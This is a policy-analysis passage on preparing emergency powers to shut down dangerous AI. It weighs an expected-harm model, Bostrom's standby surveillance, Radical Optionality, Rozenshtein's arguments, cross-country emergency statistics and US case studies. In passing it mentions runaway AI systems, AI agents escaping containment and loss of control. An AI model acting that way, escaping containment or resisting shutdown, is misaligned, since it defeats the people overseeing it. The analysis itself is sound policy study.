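Suppose that p = 0.2, d = 0.5, h_i = 50, h_b = 10, q = 0.3, m = 0.2 and A = 50. The units of harm are arbitrary, because doubling every harm leaves the comparison unchanged. The left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.2 × 50 = 3, so preparing is slightly better, with an expected harm of 9 instead of 10.

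If m is 0.4, the right side rises to 6 and preparing is the worse choice. If only one number changes, preparing breaks even when m is about 0.27 or when d is 0.375. To break even, d has to be nearly twice m. Even if officials always kept to the bounded power, preparing would be the worse choice once m passed about 0.53.

Fear of AI alone doesn't determine whether someone should support preparing. Someone who thinks a crisis is twice as likely as in the example, but expects officials to keep to the bounded power only one time in ten, gets 1.6 on the left and should still oppose preparing. Someone who expects a bad president can support preparing if the limits are strong or the power adds little to what presidents already have.

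The example may undervalue preparation because it treats officials who go beyond the prepared power as if they had no preparation at all. A trained duty team and working off switches could make even an overbroad response less damaging. If they cut its harm from 50 to 40, the left side would rise from 4 to 5. But the same staff and tools could also make overreach more effective, which would lower the figure.

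### Emergencies that nobody needed

Kindling adds another cost. Let k be the extra chance that officials, having a power ready, declare an emergency that did not call for one. If they keep to the bounded power, the expected cost is k·h_b, and the condition becomes:

p·d·(h_i − h_b) > q·m·A + k·h_b

In the example, preparing has an advantage of 1 and h_b is 10, so a one-in-ten chance of a needless emergency cancels it. That threshold may be too favorable to preparation. If officials also exceed the bounded power half the time in needless emergencies, the average harm is 30 and the break-even k falls to about 0.03. But a false alarm involves no runaway system doing damage, so the harm would be smaller than in a real crisis.

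The potential harm also depends on the size of the prepared response, because a power can have precise limits and still be huge. The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin, quoted by Windows Central, wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacency. Using that ability in a false alarm would do far more harm than taking one company's model offline for a weekend.

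### Long periods and permanent harms

The example covers a single period, but a prepared capacity may last for decades. Suppose the example's numbers describe one four-year presidential term. The chance of abuse in that term is q·m, or 6 per cent. Over five terms, the chance of at least one abuse is about 27 per cent, and the expected harm is about 13. If the danger of an AI crisis lasts only a few years, the benefit of preparing stays at 4. If each term brings a new danger of the same size, the benefit grows along with the expected harm.

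This favours giving the capacity itself an expiry date. A time limit on each declared emergency offers less protection, because the statute, the staff and the tools remain after the declaration lapses. Ackerman's rising majorities, for example, would end an emergency but leave all three in place for the next one.

Averaging also counts permanent harms as merely large. A government can compensate a company for a mistaken shutdown, but voters may have no way to remove a government that has used its control over AI to stay in office. Suppose one abuse in a hundred caused a permanent harm of 5,000. A would then be about 100 and the right side about 6. But AI disasters can be permanent too. If one improvised response in a hundred failed to prevent a disaster of that size, h_i would also be about 100 and the left side about 9. So the result can depend on two remote possibilities, and there is little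 historical evidence of how likely either one is.

### Bostrom's system on standby

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the case for building a dangerous capacity and leaving it mostly unused. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. A few people would use it whatever the punishment, so governments would have to catch them beforehand. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a neck device with cameras and microphones, while AI software checks for suspicious movements. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

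He argues for building such a system early because it would take many years to build, while there might be only hours or days of warning. He therefore suggests that governments could develop the capability in advance and at first use only a small part of it. The same reasoning applies to AI emergencies that develop quickly, since training a duty team or installing off switches takes more than a few hours.

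Bostrom admits that a system on standby already carries some of the dangers of one in use. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and available to anyone who wanted to misuse them. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". He accepts that building such a system means taking a risk even if nobody intends to activate it, so Jackson's warning applies to equipment as well.

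Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to agree before the system operates, and could show each official only the information they need. In the model this lowers m, though he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse project begun in a panic. Lastly, he thinks the protection might be worth some added risk of totalitarianism.

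Modelling the pre-emption argument requires a new term for the machinery that an improvised response leaves behind for later holders. If an abusive holder could always exploit that machinery, with the same harm of 50, preparing would avoid 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.5 of expected abuse by making improvisation less common. But it would create 3 of its own, because the prepared system exists whether or not a crisis comes, while the improvised one appears only after a crisis. With these numbers, preparing lowers the total risk of abuse only if the chance of a crisis is above 40 per cent. Bostrom's argument is therefore better suited to someone who regards an AI emergency as nearly inevitable.

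He may still be right about how harsh a panicked response would be. He expects that after bombers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Estimates of h_i should allow for that kind of reaction.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that p can depend on preparation too. He thinks totalitarian rule produces many of the people who would want to destroy civilisation, and that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalise more people, even if the government meant well. In the worked example, preparation would lose its advantage if it raised the chance of a crisis from 20 to just over 23 per cent. But Ćirković illustrates the effect with a character from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* and doesn't estimate its size. The effect also seems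 less likely with AI shutdowns, since an off switch in a data centre gives ordinary people much less to resent than a camera around the neck.

Bostrom set out to show that the possibility of a catastrophic invention is one more reason to build the capacities his system involves. He said that other considerations might outweigh this reason, and he did not decide whether the system's benefits exceed its dangers.

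### Preparing without a new power to give orders

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid restrictive AI rules for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. They want governments to prepare in ways that give little power to anyone who might abuse it. They think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that building the necessary institutions will also take years. Their proposals include requiring AI companies to report safety information to a federal agency, protecting employees who report dangers, and funding government testing of models. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts for officials to call on in an emergency. Winter and Bullock support almost unlimited spending on such measures because they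 think even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the money.

In the model, these measures mainly reduce h_i, the harm of improvising. Winter and Bullock expect a better-informed government to react less heavy-handedly in an emergency, and that could be true even if it has to improvise its legal authority. Suppose information and expert staff cut h_i from 50 to 35. With p at 0.2, that reduces expected harm by 3, even without a new power to order shutdowns. Adding the bounded power would then prevent only 0.2 × 0.5 × 25 = 2.5 more, which is less than the abuse risk, still 3. So the case for adding the power to order shutdowns weakens as these measures become more effective.

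Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because they worry about abuse. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, they think the government appears to be using wartime powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, they might also want the executive to cut a company out of military supply chains or force it to change a dangerous model. They acknowledge that a loss of control over a very capable AI system would call for quick executive action, but their proposals leave that case to existing powers.

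They also answer the objection that regulators given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They would rely on oversight by elected officials, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. White House oversight can restrain an overzealous agency, but it can't protect against a president who wants to abuse the agency's power. When Bullock (2026) restated the argument in July, he said he could not promise that nobody would abuse the new authorities. A reader commented on his article that the Supreme Court had just ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thought this would make it harder to build an expert staff.

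Winter and Bullock are probably right that their measures add little to m. Gathering information can be dangerous, as the FBI's old index of people to detain showed, but reports on the safety tests of a handful of companies are far less useful to a persecutor than a list of dissidents. Others at the institute want more. Mackenzie Arnold, its head of US law and policy, called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident, after several failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, the institute's own site. Depending on how Congress defined them, those capabilities could include the authority to issue orders, which the essay avoided.

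### When the abuser declares the emergency

The model treats the crisis and the abuse as separate events, but the same president could be responsible for both. Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) argues that emergency powers used to be tolerable because emergencies were rare and ended. He expects AI to remove both limits by letting foreign attackers strike faster and more often, so that the threat never recedes.

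In Rozenshtein's example, an adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, banks or water treatment. Within hours the president invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the main law on economic emergencies), the Defense Production Act (which covers private industry) and his own constitutional authority. Officials begin monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues, and the next emergency builds on it. He thinks the president would get away with this because he can act before Congress reacts, classify the details and count on judges to defer to him.

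This story supports parts of both arguments. The president has no purpose-built AI power and improvises a broad response whose machinery remains in place, as supporters of preparation would predict. But he does it with laws he already has, and a narrower statute might not have stopped him. If such laws are always available, both d and m are low. In the worked example, if officials kept to the bounded power one time in ten, preparing would be worthwhile only if m were below about 0.05.

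Rozenshtein also warns that the president's AI systems may soon assess threats and decide what counts as an emergency. This affects the calculation. Suppose well-meaning officials keep to the bounded power half the time, but the 30 per cent of holders who are willing to abuse it never do. The average d is then 0.35, below the break-even point of 0.375. The left side falls to 2.8 against 3 on the right, so preparing the power is the worse choice even before counting needless emergencies. An abusive president would also do harm by improvising without a prepared power, but preparing one wouldn't prevent that harm because he would ignore its limits.

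AI could also weaken the limits by replacing the people a president relies on to carry out orders. According to Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, whose authors include Rozenshtein and Winter, AI agents that took over this work would by default obey, would not fear prosecution under the next president and would not leak. They could also finish a task before a court had time to stop it. All of this would raise m, although the paper acknowledges that AI had not yet transformed how the executive branch works.

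Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could end emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. In the model, this would reduce the harm of a needless emergency and might lower m, but a president could veto the bill or interpret the law narrowly. Rozenshtein admits to being "more confident in the diagnosis than the prescription". Jackson's reasoning in the steel case implies that someone other than the president should have to confirm that an AI emergency exists. This requirement would address the overlap more directly, but it would also slow the response, which could raise h_b in a crisis that develops within hours.

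## What statistics across countries show about emergency powers

All the probabilities in the worked example are invented, but researchers have measured a few related ones by comparing countries that declare a state of emergency with countries that don't. A declaration usually shifts power from the legislature and the courts to the executive and lets the executive suspend some rights. About nine in ten national constitutions provide for states of emergency, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014.

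None of these studies concerns AI, and most examine constitutions, whereas an AI shutdown power would almost certainly be a statute. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt explain in *State of Emergency* (2024) that they study constitutions because legislators can rewrite a statute quickly, even during a crisis, so a statute does not really bind anyone. If they are right, the limits on an AI shutdown power would be weaker than the ones in most of these studies.

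### Democracies under a state of emergency

Leaders who ask for extra power to meet a threat may use it against the press, the courts or the opposition. If they often do, democracies should decline more often during emergencies than at other times. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) provides the most direct statistical evidence on this drift. It studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline while under a state of emergency.

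The 75 per cent increase is relative, so the absolute change may be small. If a democracy has a 3 per cent chance of declining in an ordinary year, its chance in a year under an emergency would be just over 5 per cent. The estimate also depends on how the researchers set up the analysis. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), reported 59 per cent for the same number of democracies over the same years.

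A declared emergency may speed up a democracy's decline, but it may also be a symptom of an illness the country already had, like the fever in the earlier title. Telling the two apart is the main difficulty, and an invented example shows how much difference it could make. The example covers 1,000 years of democratic government across many countries. In 200 of those years the country is in trouble, perhaps from a failing economy or street violence, and has an 8 per cent chance of declining. In the other 800 the chance is 2 per cent. Troubled countries are under an emergency 40 per cent of the time, and the others 10 per cent. That makes 160 years under an emergency, half of them in troubled countries, and 8 declines occur in those years, a rate of 5 per cent. The remaining 840 years contain 24 declines, a rate of about 2.9 per cent. Democracies in this example are 75 per cent more likely to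 decline under an emergency, even though emergencies do no harm.

Statisticians can adjust for measurable problems, such as a recession, but not for a leader's intentions. A leader who already means to dismantle democracy has the most reason to declare an emergency. Turkey's President Erdoğan declared one after the failed coup of July 2016. According to *State of Emergency*, the emergency enabled him to detain thousands of people without trial, dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and change the constitution to give the president more power.

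But the loaded-weapon argument requires only that emergency powers help leaders who were already dangerous, not that they corrupt leaders who would otherwise have behaved well. The 75 per cent figure cannot settle whether they do that either, because nobody knows how much Erdoğan would have managed without the declaration. In 2019 Lührmann and Rooney applied their results to the United States in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*. They thought Trump's declaration put the country at real risk, but that the resistance to it showed American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's.

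The data also leave out undeclared emergencies. A committee of the International Law Association reported in 2025 that states have taken emergency measures both with and without a formal declaration. In India, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government has used presidential orders so heavily that they amount to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only declarations treats such a period as normal. It may also not distinguish a few hours of martial law, as in South Korea in December 2024, from an emergency that a government renews for years.

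### Why governments declare emergencies

If emergency powers encourage emergencies, we would expect governments to declare more of them where declaring one is easier or gives the executive more power. Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index to test this. It scores each constitution from 0 to 1 on six features, with higher scores meaning more freedom for the executive. Three features cover how easy it is to declare an emergency: who can declare one, who else must agree, and how many kinds of event can justify it. The other three cover what the executive gains: whether it may dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, and seize property or censor the media.

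Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, studied declarations from 1985 to 2014. They found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters where declaring was easier, but ease made no such difference for political turmoil. Perhaps a government facing a revolt declares an emergency whatever the procedure, while a government facing a flood can do without one.

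Covid-19 allowed a cleaner comparison, because the virus reached nearly every country within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared an emergency. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) followed 158 countries day by day through the first wave. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when their constitutions gave the executive more power during one. How easy it was to declare one made no significant difference this time.

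One study of emergency declarations during an epidemic concluded that governments had acted to maximise their power and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Its own estimates contradict the second claim, since the number of recorded infections strongly predicted a declaration in all three versions of its main model. The first claim is plausible but not proven. A well-meaning government also has little reason to declare an emergency that gives it no useful powers, so the same pattern would appear if governments simply wanted the authority to impose lockdowns.

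The study then counted 132 acts by governments against journalists, including arrests, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to commit these acts than those that had not. But 52 per cent of autocracies with generous emergency clauses arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those with modest ones. There was no clear difference among democracies. The study therefore gives little evidence of drift in democracies, though it covers only the first few months of the pandemic.

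The results on declarations are a reason to let the executive gain little from declaring an AI emergency. A statute that only let an official stop a dangerous model would score close to zero on the three features that measure what the executive gains. Media freedom might be an exception, because an order against a chatbot that millions of people use for news would come close to censorship.

### Whether larger powers save lives

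Emergency clauses rest on the assumption that a stronger executive handles disasters better. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested this using natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They included only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand and adjusted for the number of people affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive larger emergency powers, and the power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this link. In severe disasters, governments with larger powers also did more damage to physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture.

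Bjørnskov and Voigt infer that governments use the extra powers for their own ends instead of rescue work. This is hard to accept because the link was about the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, and a government can't misuse emergency powers it hasn't invoked. Generous clauses may instead reflect something else about these countries, such as a tradition of domineering presidents, that also makes disaster relief worse. The model adjusts for income, region and type of government, and the researchers found no sign that disaster-prone countries write more generous clauses, but those checks can't exclude every such cause.

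Older studies disagree. As the disaster paper recounts, Davenport found in 1996 that governments were less willing to repress people where the constitution mentioned emergencies. Keith and Poe found in 2004 that tighter constraints on the executive were associated with more human rights abuses.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied terrorism and states of emergency in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Emergencies generally led to substantially more repression, and countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. But governments have good reason to keep an emergency in force where they expect more attacks, so the emergencies may not have caused the attacks. Maerz and colleagues at the V-Dem Institute, a research group that scores countries on democracy, compared violations of democratic standards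 during the pandemic with public health results in 2020. They concluded that the evidence did not support violating those standards to save lives. Their comparison covers only the pandemic's first year, before the final death tolls were known.

These studies provide little evidence about whether a prepared AI shutdown would work, which is half of the question of whether it is needed. Cutting power to a server stops whatever is running on it, unlike censoring newspapers during an earthquake, which has no effect on the earthquake. The studies are more useful as a warning against adding powers over people to an AI emergency law on the theory that the extra authority might help.

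### Whether governments keep to the limits

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government broke the rules for declaring it, exceeded its powers while it lasted, or continued it past the maximum term. They found that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and that political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did.

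Supporters of a bounded AI power can fairly cite the 13 per cent failure rate as reassuring, but it would be a mistake to use it as the chance that limits fail in the worked example. That chance applies to holders who are willing to abuse the power, and many of the governments that made the 853 declarations presumably had no wish to. Some constitutions also set so few limits that a government could do great harm without breaking any.

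Constitutions that required a second chamber of parliament to approve the emergency had more unlawful declarations. One likely reason is that every added requirement is another rule to break. If a law requires a body outside the executive to confirm an AI emergency, some officials will skip that step. A court can then see that they skipped it, as Ackerman intended with his recorded votes, but the requirement won't have stopped the first order.

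During the pandemic the usual pattern reversed. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk of unlawful behaviour was also higher in countries with better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency clauses. Detection may partly explain the result for the rule of law, because independent courts are more willing to rule against a government and so put its violations on record. The result for permissive clauses is harder to explain away, and it favours the loaded-weapon argument because broad emergency powers did not keep governments from exceeding them.

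Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, took a more hopeful view of the same period. They surveyed more than 100 countries and recorded the legal basis of each government's response and whether courts, legislatures or regional governments had resisted it. Courts insisted on proper procedure, weighed restrictions on rights against public health, and sometimes ordered governments to do more. Legislatures supervised the executive and often passed new laws for the crisis. Ginsburg and Versteeg add in *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive* that regional governments pushed back against the centre even in countries without a federal system.

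Bjørnskov and Voigt answered that dozens of lawsuits against a government also show how often it tried to exceed its powers. Both readings can be right, since executives can try to exceed their powers and be stopped. The survey covers the first months and records that checks operated, but it doesn't measure how much abuse they prevented.

Its lesson also applies poorly to AI. Ginsburg and Versteeg think a pandemic restrains the executive because it moves slowly, information about it is scattered, and the central government needs local officials to carry out its response. A runaway AI system could spread within hours, a few companies and agencies would hold the information about it, and a president could order a data centre to close without the help of local officials. Ginsburg and Versteeg contrast pandemics with national security crises, where the executive is freer, and an AI emergency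 looks much more like a security crisis.

Governments sometimes give the extra power back. In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) measured how long countries took to regain their earlier standard of institutions and civil liberties across 850 emergencies. A fair share did so very quickly. Others took much longer or may never have recovered, and recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. The measure tracks the condition of the country, so it can't show whether the emergency laws and staff also disappeared.

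*Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab 2026) describes how US governors' emergency powers grew for centuries and peaked during Covid-19, when all 50 governors used sweeping measures. Many state legislatures then cut those powers back. Schwab considers this a short-sighted overcorrection, but it is a clear exception to Higgs's idea that government never shrinks to its earlier size. However, Covid rules affected every voter, and legislators might be slower to act over an order that shut down one unpopular AI developer.

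### Countries without an emergency clause, and governments with a choice

One finding in the 2018 study supports the prepared-capacity argument. Countries whose constitutions have no emergency provisions declared emergencies significantly more often than those whose constitutions do. On its face, this means leaving a power out of the constitution does not stop governments from acting.

Only about one country in ten lacks an emergency clause, so the comparison rests on few cases. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) reports that the share of countries with a clause rose from around 70 per cent at the end of the Second World War to around 90 per cent by 2000, and has stayed there. Most of the countries without a clause have emergency statutes, so their governments were not improvising as Roosevelt's officials did in 1942. The study also counts declarations without measuring how far each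 government went, and the prepared-capacity argument depends on unprepared governments going further.

Voigt theorizes that an emergency clause might still help, because a rule agreed in advance could protect politicians and voters from the urge to "do something" after a disaster. This is close to the prepared-capacity argument, but he presents it as a justification for emergency clauses, not as a finding about how governments behave.

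Versteeg and Ginsburg, whose essay is summarised in Harvard Law Review's *States of Emergencies*, found that governments had three kinds of law to choose from during Covid-19: a constitutional state of emergency, existing laws on public health or disasters, and new emergency legislation. International IDEA's *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021) lists influences on this choice that include the adequacy of existing laws, a country's past experience of emergencies and its political environment. Any of these could also affect how a government behaves afterwards, so a simple comparison of the three groups would not show what the choice of law caused.

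No cross-country study measures displacement directly. Such a study would compare similar crises in countries with and without a narrow power, and record how broad each response was. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019) codes the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012, which would supply the legal data. Researchers would still have to record which power officials used in each crisis and what they did with it.

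The 2021 Covid study comes closest to such a test. Some constitutions let the executive make law by decree without declaring an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt split countries at the median by the strength of these decree powers and by how much power an emergency clause would add, then compared the share of each group that declared an emergency.

| Type of government | Powers gained by declaring | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
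|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | Small | 79% | 41% |
| Democracies | Large | 79% | 60% |
| Autocracies | Small | 18% | 45% |
| Autocracies | Large | 57% | 20% |

In three of the four rows, governments with strong decree powers declared fewer emergencies. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees and never declared a state of emergency. India's government imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree without involving parliament. Both countries had bad experiences with earlier emergencies, which may have made openly declaring one unattractive. The groups surely differ in other ways, and autocracies with little to gain from declaring show the opposite pattern.

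Still, the figures suggest that officials substitute one power for another, as they must if a bounded power is to displace a broader one. In Argentina and India, though, officials used the less conspicuous power in place of the one that requires an open declaration. If officials overseeing AI behave the same way, a bounded shutdown power will displace a broader one only where it is also easier to use.

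## Case studies of emergency powers that were ready in advance

Unlike cross-country statistics, histories of individual powers can trace a power from the people who drafted it to the people who inherited it. The three cases below are an American detention law that no president ever invoked, a pair of American statutes on national emergencies that presidents now invoke several times a term, and South Korea's martial law clause, which a president misused in December 2024 after it had gone unused for more than forty years.

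### The detention law of 1950

In the summer of 1950, just after the United States went to war in Korea, Congress was preparing to make communist organisations register with the government. Liberal Democrats in the Senate thought registration would punish people for their opinions, but they feared looking soft on communism, so they offered an alternative bill. It became the Emergency Detention Act, which Cole later cited against Ackerman. The act let the Attorney General detain anyone who would probably commit espionage or sabotage, once the president had declared an emergency. The historian Masumi Izumi (2006), in *Alienable Citizenship*, traces the act to the wartime removal of Japanese Americans.

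Several of the people behind the bill knew that episode firsthand. Hubert Humphrey, a co-sponsor, had helped Japanese Americans settle in Minneapolis as the city's mayor. Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois and his allies asked two lawyers to draft the bill. One of them, Joseph Rauh, had helped advise Attorney General Biddle in February 1942 that military necessity might justify excluding an ethnic group. The drafters worked over a weekend with a copy of Britain's wartime detention regulation in front of them.

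Douglas defended the bill with an early version of the prepared-capacity argument. He told the Senate that if the executive might have the power to detain people anyway, it was "far better to give it explicit authority to act" and to attach safeguards. He compared the registration bill to a blunderbuss and his own to a rifle.

On paper, the act had real safeguards. A president could declare the emergency only in case of war, invasion, or insurrection in aid of a foreign enemy. The Attorney General had to issue a warrant, and only Justice Department officers, not the army, could make arrests. A hearing officer then had to find probable cause. A review board could free detainees and compensate them for lost income, and anyone it refused to release could go to court. A committee of the American Civil Liberties Union recommended that the organisation not oppose the act. One of the committee's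 three members, Edward Ennis, had fought the 1942 removal from inside the Justice Department and considered resigning over it.

The sponsors meant their bill, which granted a bounded power, to replace the broader registration bill. Instead, the Senate majority leader proposed adding it to the registration bill, and conservatives who had attacked it as a concentration camp law were delighted. Congress passed the two together by 313 to 20 in the House and 51 to 7 in the Senate, then overrode President Truman's veto. Izumi notes that the liberals had to vote against their own proposal.

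The House negotiators had worried that detention might be unconstitutional, but they satisfied themselves by citing the court decisions that upheld the wartime programme, which they thought gave "ample authority". Legislators were therefore relying on the precedent Jackson had warned about less than six years after he wrote his warning. Cole overlooks this use of *Korematsu* in remarking that later lawyers cited it only as an example of what not to do.

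In 1952 the Justice Department finished preparing six detention camps. One was Tule Lake in California, which had held more than 18,000 Japanese Americans at its wartime peak. The department was spending $750,000 a year to keep the camps ready for up to 15,000 people, and it kept them on standby until 1957. By Cole's figures, the FBI's index of people to arrest listed over 11,000 more people in 1954 than the camps could hold.

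The FBI had begun keeping such lists at the end of the 1930s, when there was no detention statute. Izumi finds that once there was a statute, the FBI ignored its procedures. A Senate committee under Frank Church reported in 1976 that the Justice Department already had a secret plan for mass arrests and had told the FBI to keep preparing under that plan instead of the act. The plan involved suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Officials had a limited power, carefully drafted by people who distrusted them, but privately intended to use a broader one.

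Both sides can use this evidence. The early lists support the claim that security agencies prepare whether or not legislators let them, and make it hard to tell how much the act added. Izumi cites the political scientist William Keller, who blamed the liberals' strategy for turning the FBI into something close to a political police force. She thinks he overstates their part, because the Truman administration never fully backed the act, but she has little doubt that its passage helped the FBI's domestic surveillance grow. On displacement, however, the case clearly counts against the prepared-capacity argument.

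The trigger was the only limit that nobody broke. Douglas himself had suggested declaring the emergency as soon as the act passed, in which case the new power would itself have prompted the emergency, but neither Truman nor any later president declared one. The act's wording may have restrained them, or they may never have wanted to fill the camps.

The campaign for repeal began outside the government. In 1966 the journalist Charles Allen published a booklet about the old camp sites, and a rumour spread among black and radical student groups that the government was about to round them up. Japanese American activists, many of them the children of internees, persuaded the Japanese American Citizens League to campaign against the act in 1968. Former internees who had rarely spoken of the camps, even to their families, began to describe them in public. When a House committee held hearings in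 1970, almost all the witnesses who wanted to keep the law were former internal security officials. Even the Justice Department recommended repeal, and Congress repealed the act in September 1971.

Congress also provided that the government could not detain any citizen "except pursuant to an Act of Congress", which made the law stricter than it had been before 1950. In 2003 a federal appeals court relied on that provision when it ordered the government to release Jose Padilla from military custody, much as Ackerman thought judges would have relied on a framework statute. The Supreme Court set the order aside the next year because Padilla's lawyers had filed in the wrong district.

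The case supports the warning more than the reply, though, as Cole argued, the harm came from preparing the power rather than using it. An emergency power over AI may also be harder to repeal. By 1971 the camps had been without funds for fourteen years, and no office stood to lose much from repeal. A government that wants to stop a runaway model at an hour's notice needs a permanent staff with a budget, and those staff will have reasons to defend the law their jobs depend on.

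### The emergency statutes that lost their veto

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to control old emergency powers. A Senate committee had found four declared emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1933, and about 470 statutory provisions that gave presidents extra authority in a crisis. The act requires the president to announce an emergency publicly and renew it each year to keep it in force. As The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out, the act does not define the powers a declaration brings, which remain scattered across other laws.

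The most important of those laws is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president block or regulate dealings with foreigners. It applies to "any unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)* (2025).

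The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by simple majorities in both houses, without the president's approval. That check disappeared because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had come to the United States as a student and overstayed his visa. Immigration officials let him remain, but the House of Representatives voted to overrule them, using a power it had reserved to itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change anybody's legal position by such a vote. It must pass a measure through both houses and present it to the president, who may veto it.

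This reasoning also applied to the emergency statute, so in 1985 Congress replaced the simple vote with a resolution that the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes took 218 representatives and 51 senators before *Chadha*, and now takes 290 and 67 if every member votes. In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

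This happened without any president breaking a limit or stretching the meaning of a word. The Court removed the check but left the powers in place, so presidents have since held them on terms that the legislators of 1976 never agreed to. Something similar could happen to an AI shutdown law if its main safeguard turned out to be unconstitutional. Legislators can guard against this by providing that the power ends if a court strikes down the safeguard. They can also make the power expire unless Congress votes to continue it, which *Chadha* allows because the president has already signed the law containing the end date.

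Congress's remaining check on emergency powers works only if a majority is willing to use it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives a House committee fifteen calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency. In March 2025 the Republican majority in the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against one of Trump's tariff emergencies.

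Declaring a national emergency now gives a US president access to powers in 137 statutory provisions, according to Elizabeth Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Goitein directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours tighter limits on these powers. Some of the provisions are trivial, but others would let a president freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, or shut down or take over communications facilities.

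Forty-eight emergencies were in force, according to The Preamble's title. The oldest, which President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, was still running in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The Council on Foreign Relations has charted a steady climb in the number of IEEPA emergencies since the mid-1980s. The climb probably has more to do with presidents coming to treat IEEPA as the ordinary legal basis for foreign sanctions than with Congress losing its easy veto, which happened at about the time the climb began. Goitein says that Congress largely went along with the presidents' use of IEEPA.

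For a long time, presidents rarely declared emergencies except to impose sanctions. Goitein counts only five other declarations before 2019, all after sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Then Trump declared the border emergency to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. He said he could have built it over a longer period and "didn't need to do this". In 2022 President Biden tried to use emergency authority to cancel student debt, and the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. Presidents averaged about seven every four years between 1981 and 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review.

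Congress barely changed the statutes between 1985 and 2019, but presidents became more willing to use them in policy disputes. Goitein calls the earlier period one of self-restraint. If she is right, those four decades were little evidence of how well the limits would work against a president who did not hold back.

In 2025 Trump took the drift further by using IEEPA to impose tariffs, which no earlier president had done. The act lists the economic measures a president may take, and tariffs are not among them. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and imposed tariffs under both. On 2 April he announced a 10 per cent tariff on most imports, with higher rates for certain countries. The tariffs blur the line between a bounded power and an improvised one, because Trump improvised by reading a new power into a statute that Congress had passed to restrain presidents.

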